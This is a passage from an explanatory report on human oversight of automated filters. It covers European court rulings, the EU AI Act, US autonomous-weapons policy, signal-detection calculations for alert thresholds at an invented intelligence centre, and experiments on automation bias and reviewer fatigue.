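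The CJEU (2022) cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that human reviewers had found the match wrong for at least five out of every six people identified. The court still upheld the system, on a restrictive reading of the directive, partly because automated processing had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly. By the SCHUFA test, these reviewers were doing much of the deciding, since they overturned most of the automated matches.

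The court requires member states to give human reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for judging whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in a relevant crime. The unit must document both the review and the automated processing so that others can check whether they were lawful. If the reviewers find no basis for a reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the match on. The authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to the automated one.

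The court also set conditions for the filter. Because the directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria, the court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It feared that nobody would be able to work out why such a program had produced a match, which might make human review of the match redundant and leave passengers with no effective way to challenge the result. A model that is trained once and changes only when staff approve a new version might fall outside the literal ban, but the worry about opacity would still apply. The court also required the criteria to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. The centre's filter kept the orders for fertiliser but dropped the letter about the farm, so it would do badly on this requirement.

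With written criteria and proper records, the centre's 12-minute reviews of 400 alerts might satisfy this judgment. The judgment requires much less for the 999,600 unread items. The court acknowledged that "false negatives", or misses, were possible, but cited no figure for them and held that they did not make the system unsuitable. The Commission could count wrong matches because staff had reviewed the matches, but nobody had reviewed the passengers the computer passed over. The judgment does require units to update their criteria regularly to react to developments in the fight against terrorism and serious crime. That might reduce misses, but the court explicitly asked only for fewer false alarms.

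The judgment also makes it harder to find passengers the system should have flagged. The authorities may obtain and reassess the record of a passenger who raised no suspicion only if new circumstances justify it. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must approve the request first. This protects a great many innocent travellers from repeated scrutiny, but the police cannot search the records of unflagged passengers just to check for misses.

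### Safeguards at each stage of interception

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, examined a longer chain of filtering in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Campaign groups and others brought the case over the bulk interception of communications by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The British government gave an unusually detailed account of how the agency chose what to keep.

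GCHQ used "selectors", or search terms, to pick out communications. Some were "strong selectors" linked to a particular target. If a communication was checked only against these, the system discarded it immediately unless it matched. For "complex queries", which combined several criteria, the system held communications for a few days and then deleted those it had not selected. An analyst who added a selector had to choose text from a drop-down menu and then explain in their own words why the search was necessary and proportionate. Selectors meant to discover new targets could run for at most three months before a review. The government said a judge could not approve every selector in advance, because GCHQ used many thousands and sometimes had to change them quickly.

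The government also argued that discarding a communication almost at once interfered with the sender's privacy only to "the most minimal degree". It defended this practice for the content of many messages. But GCHQ kept communications data, such as records of who contacted whom, for up to several months even if the first search had not selected it. The government wanted analysts to be able to return to this data because an item that seemed uninteresting at first might later turn out to be part of a threat.

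The court divided bulk interception into four stages: intercepting and initially retaining communications, applying selectors, having analysts examine the results, and keeping and using the final product. According to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the court held that interference with privacy grows with each stage, and that the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines the material. It called for "end-to-end safeguards", which meant assessing at every stage whether the measures were necessary and proportionate. It also said an independent body should authorise the operation at the outset, when its purpose and scope were being defined.

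The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that the British interception arrangements had violated the right to private life, and it identified three fundamental deficiencies. No independent body had authorised the interception, warrant applications had not included the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to an individual had not needed prior internal authorisation. The last two concern the filter, and all three concern decisions made before an analyst opens anything.

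This judgment would change more at the centre than either of the others, because the rule-setter could no longer settle the most important questions alone. Before any of the million items arrived, an independent body would have to approve the operation's purpose and see what categories of search term it would use. To search for the farmer's telephone number, the rule-setter would need permission from someone else in the organisation.

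But he would have to justify his choices mainly in terms of privacy. The 999,600 unread items would get the fewest safeguards, because a message intrudes least on privacy when nobody reads it. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the sender, but it does nothing for someone who would have been saved if an analyst had read a warning. A body reviewing the rule about commercial mail would probably approve of it, because it keeps analysts from reading the letters of thousands of uninvolved people. The body would have to examine what the filter leaves out, as well as what it lets through, to discover that the rule also removes evidence of innocence.

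### European and American rules

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include some systems used in policing, border control, employment and credit scoring. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it), interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

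Article 14 partly covers the filtering stage. Someone who properly understands a filter's limitations should know roughly how much it misses and what kinds of item it drops. But the powers to disregard and reverse an output, like those in the EDPS checklist, do not help with a discarded message. A stricter provision on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a similar gap because nobody has to check the faces the system did not match. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing and border control.

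Another provision of the Act could exempt some filters. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The filter's scoring of suspects would not qualify, but a separate tool that removed commercial mail might. This exemption is in tension with the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU did not accept that labelling a step "preparatory" settles whether it counts as a decision.

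The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency's filter would normally fall outside it. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone else either. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

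The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires rigorous testing and, for many autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before the department develops or fields them.

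The directive covers filtering only when the filter is part of a weapon, and even then it is fairly lenient. A weapon that identifies possible targets, ranks them and cues them to an operator counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator selects the targets to engage, and it generally does not need the senior review. The software that produces the options therefore gets less scrutiny because an operator chooses among them. The directive does not cover intelligence software that is not part of a weapon system, even if its output ends up on a target list.

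*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a regulatory gap for AI in target development. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks that talk of a human in the loop helps to hide this gap, because whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the process. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next vehicle. By the same reasoning, the reviewer is in the loop if the process starts with an alert. If it starts with the day's million items, she has no part in what happens to most of them.

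DiNapoli wants the department to drop the phrase and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for developing, selecting and engaging targets, with different forms of control at different stages. He argues that the US already applies such a standard in practice, though in a disjointed way. One rule he cites, from a 2024 White House framework, does cover steps before the final act. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover a warning system that filters what the president hears, but this rule applies only to nuclear decisions.

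### The dispute over a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The 128 member states decide by consensus, and the US, Russia and other major military powers blocked the proposal, the legal news service Jurist reported. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished.

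Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

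Amoroso and colleagues also argue that military competition gives armies a reason to shorten their deliberations, because each fears defeat by a rival with faster decision-support systems. A state that insisted on careful review would bear that risk alone, whereas a treaty could require every state to review carefully. This argument depends on states complying and on others being able to tell whether they had. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish how long an officer spent on a recommendation than to count missiles.

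The US preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies. In an earlier working paper, Russia had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its appeal to existing law has some force, because armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions before an attack, whatever technology they use. Amoroso and colleagues themselves think that existing law can be read as requiring meaningful human control over decision-support systems, and they rely on it when they condemn the reported practice in Gaza.

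Much of the dispute is therefore about whether general duties are specific enough to guide and restrain an army. A commander can accept the duty to take precautions and still maintain that 20 seconds of review is enough. A binding protocol could specify what the reviewer must know and be able to do, which would make a token check harder to defend. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the US and Russia might stay out. They might be more willing to join a voluntary framework, but they could disregard it with few legal consequences.

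Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the outcome as diluted.

Neither a protocol nor a framework would necessarily cover the filters discussed here. The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A system that chooses candidate targets and discards the rest falls outside that description if an officer approves each target, even if the officer knows nothing about what it discarded. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a treaty on military AI that goes beyond autonomous weapons. They recognise that relations between the major powers make this unlikely soon, and suggest that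 states start by writing the extended requirement into their own military manuals and operating procedures.

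## Where to set an alert threshold

None of these laws sets the score at which a filter should raise an alert, so someone in each organisation has to choose one. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later applied to human judgement, shows what the choice involves. Anyone can also use the theory to work out how serious a miss would have to be to justify an existing threshold, even if nobody in the organisation has ever discussed the question.

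### Two overlapping distributions

Doctors screen for glaucoma by measuring the pressure inside the eye. High pressure usually goes with the disease, but some healthy eyes have high pressure and some diseased eyes do not. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an illustration in which healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats 30 or more as positive will miss some diseased eyes and raise false alarms about some healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

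A filter tends to score genuine items higher than ordinary ones, but the two distributions overlap. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) applies this to algorithms that select air passengers for extra screening or names for a no-fly list. However accurate the algorithm is, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones.

Signal detection theory separates a filter's sensitivity from its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate genuine items from ordinary ones. It depends on the filter and its data, whereas someone chooses the threshold. If the scores for genuine and ordinary items follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, a single number describes the sensitivity. This number, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

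Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give the example of a medical test with a d′ of 2. A threshold one standard deviation above the healthy average detects 84 per cent of sick people and wrongly flags 16 per cent of healthy ones. Raising it to 2.5 standard deviations cuts the false-alarm rate to about 1 per cent, but the detection rate falls to 31 per cent. The change doesn't affect how well the test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. A detection rate is therefore almost meaningless without the false-alarm rate, since a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 per cent.

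Given both rates, the formula for sensitivity is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In this formula, z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the average of a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below the average, so z(0.5) is 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.282 standard deviations above the average, so z(0.9) is 1.282. Psychologists use the same formula for human observers, as in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which concerns things people fail to notice.

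### The centre's filter, step by step

Suppose the developer of the filter at the invented centre advertises a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.01) is −2.326, d′ is 1.282 + 2.326, or about 3.608. This is a very good filter, which would score a randomly chosen genuine item above a randomly chosen ordinary one 99.5 per cent of the time.

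The day's million items contain 50 genuine ones and 999,950 ordinary ones, so the developer's setting produces:

- 0.90 × 50 = 45 alerts on genuine items;
- 0.01 × 999,950 = 9,999.5 false alarms;
- 45 + 9,999.5 = 10,044.5 alerts, or about 10,045.

Precision is 45 ÷ 10,044.5, or 0.45 per cent. The general formula, where p is the base rate, is:

precision = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

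The team's 4,800 minutes a day (288,000 seconds) allow about 29 seconds for each of the 10,044.5 alerts, instead of 12 minutes. If the analysts kept to 12 minutes and opened 400 alerts at random, they would find fewer than two (400 × 0.45 per cent) of the 45 genuine items the filter had flagged that day.

To get down to 400 alerts, the rule-setter has to raise the threshold from the developer's 2.326 standard deviations above the ordinary items' average. I found by trial and error that the new threshold is about 3.374. Only 0.03705 per cent of ordinary items score higher than that, which makes 370 false alarms. The genuine items' average is 3.608 on the same scale, 0.234 standard deviations above the new threshold, so 59 per cent of genuine items are flagged. That is about 30 genuine items flagged and 20 missed. Precision rises to 30 ÷ 400, or 7.5 per cent.

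So a filter that seems almost perfect when it compares two items at a time misses two-fifths of what the centre is looking for, because there are so many ordinary items. A genuine item with an average score ranks below about 150 of them, and the lower-scoring half of the genuine items rank below more.

### What the threshold implies about a miss

If the rule-setter lowers the threshold slightly, a few more items become alerts. Most are false alarms, but some are genuine items that the filter would otherwise have missed. The change is worthwhile if those misses would have done more harm than the added false alarms. The best threshold is the score at which the two harms are equal.

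The formula for that point uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among genuine items than among ordinary ones. The filter should raise an alert when the ratio exceeds:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

An alert should require stronger evidence when the target is rarer or false alarms have worse consequences, and weaker evidence when misses have worse consequences. Swets and colleagues also count the benefits of correct decisions. One can include these by measuring how much worse each error is than the correct decision about the same item.

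At the centre, (1 − p) / p is 999,950 ÷ 50, or 19,999. Suppose the director believes that a miss is 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm. Then β is 19,999 ÷ 10,000, or about 2. With equal-width bell curves, the matching threshold is:

threshold = (ln β) / d′ + d′ / 2 = 0.693 / 3.608 + 1.804 = 1.996

An alert threshold of 1.996 would flag about 2.3 per cent of ordinary items and 94.6 per cent of genuine ones. That makes 22,960 false alarms and 47 genuine alerts, about 23,000 in total. The centre would need about 575 analysts to review them properly.

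The same calculation in reverse shows how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for 400 alerts to be the right number. The likelihood ratio at a threshold of 3.374 is e to the power (d′ × threshold − d′² / 2). The exponent is 12.173 − 6.509, or about 5.665, so the likelihood ratio is about 288. Dividing 19,999 by 288 gives about 69. The centre's threshold is therefore optimal only if a miss is about 69 times as bad as a false alarm.

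| Threshold (standard deviations) | Alerts a day | Genuine items found | Missed | Precision | Time per alert | Optimal if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 23,007 | 47 | 3 | 0.21% | 13 seconds | 10,000 false alarms |
| 2.33 | 10,045 | 45 | 5 | 0.45% | 29 seconds | about 3,000 false alarms |
| 3.37 | 400 | 30 | 20 | 7.5% | 12 minutes | about 69 false alarms |

The figure of 69 also means that, at the 400-alert threshold, the centre must accept about 69 more false alarms to find one more genuine item. Two extra analysts could open another 80 alerts a day and would find about one more genuine item among them. If the only harm from a false alarm is 12 minutes of review, the centre has valued a miss at less than 14 hours of one analyst's work. At a ratio of 10,000, it would be valuing a miss at 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

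The rule-setter has not made a mistake, because ten analysts can properly review only 400 alerts, however harmful a miss is. The director's budget determined the weight given to a miss, perhaps without anyone noticing. Kaivanto and Steel call this kind of calculation "reverse engineering" the values in a threshold. They also note that people may choose thresholds out of convenience or inertia, so the figure of 69 does not prove that anyone at the centre thinks a miss matters so little.

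Technical conventions can also set the relative weight of different errors. Designers of fraud filters often fix the false-alarm rate, for example at 5 per cent, and then detect as much fraud as they can. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that this rule implicitly fixes the weight given to rejecting an honest applicant relative to accepting a fraudulent one.

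### The air picture over Iraq in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and allied forces used Patriot batteries, which combine radar with interceptor missiles, to defend against ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects. (The exact quotient is nearer 4,600.)

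If the software recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for an enemy missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones over 41,000 flights, a precision of 18 per cent. The real problem was harder, because many batteries could observe the same aircraft. With about 60 batteries deployed, the task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". An error rate of one in a million would then be enough to endanger a few aircrews. Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents.

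The task force found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. In the formula for β, (1 − p) / p is 1 for a raid with as many missiles as friendly aircraft, but it was about 4,000 over Iraq. If each type of error did the same harm in both situations, the system should have required evidence about 4,000 times as strong over Iraq as in such a raid before treating an object as a missile.

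A lower threshold would be justified if misses could do great harm. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. None of those missiles caused any damage. But no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The base rate of enemy aircraft was therefore zero, and any alert about one would have been false at any threshold.

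Operators could have known from sources other than their own radar that nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board recommended giving them more oversight and control, which helps if they can give the system this information or remember it themselves. An operator who sees only the label "missile" on a screen has no more information about the base rate than the software has.

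### More than one threshold

An organisation that cannot afford more staff can try to use its reviewers' time better. One way is to set several thresholds and attach a different response to each, as Swets and colleagues suggest. The centre could give 12 minutes each to the top 300 items and one minute each to the next 1,200, which would fill the same 4,800 minutes. The top 300 contain about 28 genuine items, so the analysts would miss one or two of the 30 they find now. The next 1,200 contain about nine. The analysts would find more genuine items overall if a one-minute look were enough to recognise more than about a fifth of those nine, though following them up would take further time.

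Another kind of tier lets the machine act alone on the clearest cases. Online platforms often remove posts that score above a high threshold, keep those below a low one and send the rest to human moderators. At the centre, an item must score above about 4.55 to be more likely genuine than false. About 11 items a day do, and nearly three of them are false alarms. Sending all 11 straight to the police would save little more than two of the team's eighty hours and would put about three innocent people a day under suspicion without a human check.

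Automatic action makes more sense when a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, with a base rate of 0.0056 per cent, close to the centre's. A bank could hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the payment then went through unless an analyst had refused it. With a full team of six analysts, the best rule tested sent suspicious payments for review and automatically blocked the highest-scoring ones. Under this rule, victims lost 12 per cent of the money at stake, compared with 79 per cent when the bank did nothing. About 6 per cent of the rule's alerts were genuine.

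When the researchers made the scores much less reliable, the same rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments over 20 days, and the estimated harm was several times the value of the fraud. An automatic tier therefore needs a much better filter than a tier that only selects what people review.

### A second source of evidence

Adding a second filter can reduce both misses and false alarms, which no change of threshold can do. Suppose the centre buys another filter with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and analysts review only the items that both filters flag. If the filters' errors are independent, both will flag 81 per cent of genuine items (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01 per cent of ordinary ones (0.01 × 0.01). The analysts would get about 140 alerts a day, of which 40 would be genuine. They would have barely a third as many alerts to review and would miss half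 as many genuine items.

Adding the two scores would be better still. If their errors were independent, d′ would increase by a factor of √2 to about 5.1, and the top 400 items would include 48 of the 50 genuine ones.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. If the second filter repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 would get through instead of 100, and the team would again have more alerts than it could review. Two models trained on the same past cases will probably make many of the same mistakes. A different kind of evidence is more likely to help, provided it is reliable. Patriot crews had a second source of evidence in the electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, but the Defense Science Board found that it "performed very poorly".

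### Ranking within a fixed budget

The centre could rank the day's items and review the top 400 instead of setting a threshold. The result would be the same on an average day, and the workload would stay at 400 items on busy and quiet days. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of cybersecurity research, defines the goal as covering as many threats as possible within the analysts' time. It found that most studies nevertheless report how accurately a model classifies alerts, which does not show how many threats would be among the alerts that people review.

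A model's ranking can do worse than random selection. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model on about 1.6 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups. Reviewers had time for a quarter of the groups. The model's ranking put only 6 per cent of the groups linked to real events into that quarter, when a random selection would have included about 25 per cent. Ranking the groups by the number of alerts in them captured 42.4 per cent. The model had only the alerts' signatures and rough counts, so the result doesn't show that ranking fails in general, but it does show why an organisation should compare a model's ranking with a simple one before relying on it.

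Ranking also makes the harm from a miss harder to see. The effective threshold changes every day with the volume of traffic, and nobody has to approve the change. If a hundred genuine items arrived in one day, the team would still review 400 items and might not realise that anything had changed.

### Deferring to people who are busy or tired

Research on "learning to defer" looks for the best way to divide cases between a machine and a person. In most early versions, the machine handed over a case whenever the person was more likely to get it right. This assumed that the person was always available and consistently reliable. Recent work drops one or both of these assumptions.

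*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) objects to fixed thresholds because the numbers of posts and available moderators vary. Its alternative sends a post for review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause to other posts, estimated from the number already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) proves that in its model the best policy is a threshold that changes with the queue. The longer the queue, the less reliable the machine's answer has to be before the case goes to a person.

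In the Pix simulation, raising the threshold as the queue grew helped when the team was short-staffed. With all six analysts at work, it did worse than the fixed rule with automatic blocking, which stopped the highest-scoring payments without using any analyst time. With three analysts, 77 per cent of the fixed rule's alerts expired unread, compared with 12 per cent under the rising threshold, and the fixed rule's advantage disappeared. When the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52 per cent of the fixed rule's alerts expired, and matching the same hours to the busy periods cut this to 2 per cent. Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how fast and how accurately analysts work, so the percentages would differ in a real bank.

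Another problem is that a system that learns from its reviewers gets feedback only on the cases it sends them. If it becomes overconfident about some kind of case, it stops sending those cases, so reviewers can't correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore designed their system to assume the worst about its own reliability until it had enough reviewed cases. In tests on medical exam questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, a system that treated that confidence as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of theirs. The centre could do something equivalent by using some of the 400 reviews on items that the filter would normally leave out.

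Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning but 72 per cent in the late morning. The paper's system tracks each expert's recent accuracy and sends fewer cases to an expert whose accuracy is falling. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts fatigue from the number of cases a person has already handled, so its system can account for how sending a case now will reduce that person's accuracy on later ones.

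Both groups tested their systems on simulated experts, and the results show that allowing for fatigue can help if people tire in roughly the ways the researchers assumed. The results also give reason to doubt the centre's figure of 400 reviews a day, which is based on an analyst's fortieth review being as good as the first. People may also become less attentive when nearly every alert is false, and the formula doesn't account for this.

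### Costs, drift and adversaries

The formula requires a cost for each kind of error, and people disagree about these costs for good reasons. The centre's accountant might count a false alarm as 12 minutes of salary, but that leaves out the harm to the man who was detained over his fertiliser. If even a few false alarms lead to detentions, their average cost rises and the case for a lower threshold weakens. The cost of a miss is just as hard to settle, because one missed message may be harmless and another may contain the only warning of an attack. A range of plausible costs can still be useful. If everyone at the centre puts the ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, they all agree that 69 is too low.

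Base rates also change, with little effect on the number of alerts. If the genuine items doubled from 50 to 100 a day, the centre's alerts would rise only from 400 to about 430, while its misses would rise from 20 to about 41. In the Pix simulation, when fraud became five times as common but the team and settings stayed the same, every rule stopped less than a sixth of the victims' losses before payment.

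Ordinary items can also start to score differently. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which forecasts rare events in financial markets, chose thresholds on one set of data to produce a target number of false alarms. It warns that the number on later data may not match the target, because the distribution of scores may differ. The centre's calculation is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on the highest-scoring 0.04 per cent of ordinary items, and real scores may not follow a bell curve that far from the average. The rule-setter should therefore count actual alerts at each threshold instead of relying on the curve.

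Adversaries have a reason to change the scores deliberately. Someone who learns roughly what raises a score can split an order between several suppliers or avoid certain words. If such tactics lowered the genuine items' scores by one standard deviation, the centre would find 11 of the 50 instead of 30, and its alerts would fall only from 400 to about 382. If the threshold rises with the queue, an adversary could also send many suspicious-looking decoys and wait for it to go up. Secrecy gives some protection, but people can learn about a threshold by testing it.

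### Who should own the number

One named person who can also change staffing should be responsible for the threshold. At the centre, this is the director. If the rule-setter were responsible for it, he would have to decide how many missed attacks were acceptable without being able to hire anyone to reduce them. A supplier's default setting is worse, because the supplier does not know the centre's base rate or the consequences of its errors.

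The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. The centre could divide the work similarly. The rule-setter would draw up a table like the one above, with the misses and the implied cost ratio for each threshold, and the director would choose a row and sign for it. The division cannot be perfect because, as Kaivanto and Steel recount, the philosopher Heather Douglas found value judgements in earlier technical steps too, such as deciding whether a borderline case counts as a tumour. The rule-setter makes similar judgements when he labels old messages as genuine or ordinary to train the filter, and the director should know how he made them.

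If the threshold moves automatically with the queue, the director should own the rule and its upper limit, and should hear whenever the threshold reaches that limit. The record should also give a date for reviewing the number and an estimate of the misses, which someone has to check by sampling items the filter did not flag. Because the director answers for the budget and may be tempted to give too little weight to a miss, an independent inspector should see the same table. The inspector can review it without making the threshold public, and can ask the director to defend the ratio of 69 to 1.

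## How people behave when machines choose what they see

The thresholds for the invented centre assume that analysts recognise every genuine item they open. Experiments on people who work with alarms, decision aids and AI models suggest that analysts will miss some, and that the machine affects which ones they miss.

Three effects of automated filtering are easy to confuse. After many false alarms, people may respond to alerts slowly or ignore them. When there is no alert, they may stop searching carefully. And when the machine gives a wrong answer, they may follow it even though they have the evidence to reject it. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For instance, raising the alert threshold may make people take alerts more seriously, but the system will also miss more, and people who trust it when it is silent will not look for what it missed.

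### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act when there is an alert, and reliance is the tendency not to act when there is none. If the two were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how 32 students performed with and without automated alerts. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alert, and a second had a voice alert that made no errors. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms.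 The fourth group's alert raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

People did worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid. Those who used it took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds for the unaided group, and their sensitivity (d′) was 2.04, compared with 3.03. The aid that missed failures did no significant harm on either measure, though groups of about eight are too small to rule out some harm.

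False alarms also reduced reliance. When the false-alarm-prone aid was quiet, nothing was wrong, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. But their tracking was worse than the unaided group's even before any alert, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. One explanation Dixon and his co-authors offer is that false alarms damage trust in the whole system more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm at once but may never discover a miss.

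More than half of that aid's alerts were genuine. At the centre, only three of the 40 alerts a reviewer opens each day are genuine, so she has much more reason to expect a false one. Reading alerts is her whole job, so she will probably not ignore them, but she may spend two minutes on each instead of 12. The students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95 per cent of what it missed. The reviewer cannot watch a million items, so she has to rely on the filter whether she trusts it or not.

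In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment.

An unreliable aid can be worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises research, including a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, on how reliable an aid must be to help. People do better with a very reliable aid than alone, though they would often do better still if they depended on it completely. When reliability is below about 0.75, people may keep depending on the aid when they would do better to ignore it.

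That figure is hard to apply when genuine items are rare, because a filter that never raised an alert at the centre would still classify 99.995 per cent of items correctly. Sensitivity (d′) is a better guide, and the centre's filter has a d′ of 3.6, far above the 1.35 that corresponds to a reliability of 0.75. The finding also concerns people who could do the whole task unaided, which the centre's analysts cannot. Even a filter with a d′ of 1.35 would put about one genuine item among their 400 each day, whereas random selection would find one every fifty days. A poor aid could do more harm to an air-defence operator who can read the radar directly.

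### Missing what the machine misses

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. In an omission error, people miss an event because the aid did not announce it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Other researchers reserve "automation bias" for following wrong advice and call the omission problem "complacency", as in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015).

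In Skitka's first study, 80 students completed eight simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick and responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directives about six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Telling analysts that a filter is imperfect may therefore do little to keep them searching for what it misses.

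The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students. The aid prevented errors on most events and added errors on the few it missed. Whether it is worth using depends on which events it misses. If adversaries are trying to get past a filter, its misses may include the most dangerous items.

Nobody at the centre can search the unread items, so omission errors there take a different form. The reviewer who read the fertiliser orders found no innocent explanation in the file. If she concluded that none existed, she was relying on the filter much as the students relied on their aid, and had less reason to call a colleague or check another database.

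### Rare targets and long watches

People are also more likely to miss things when those things are rare, even without a machine. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

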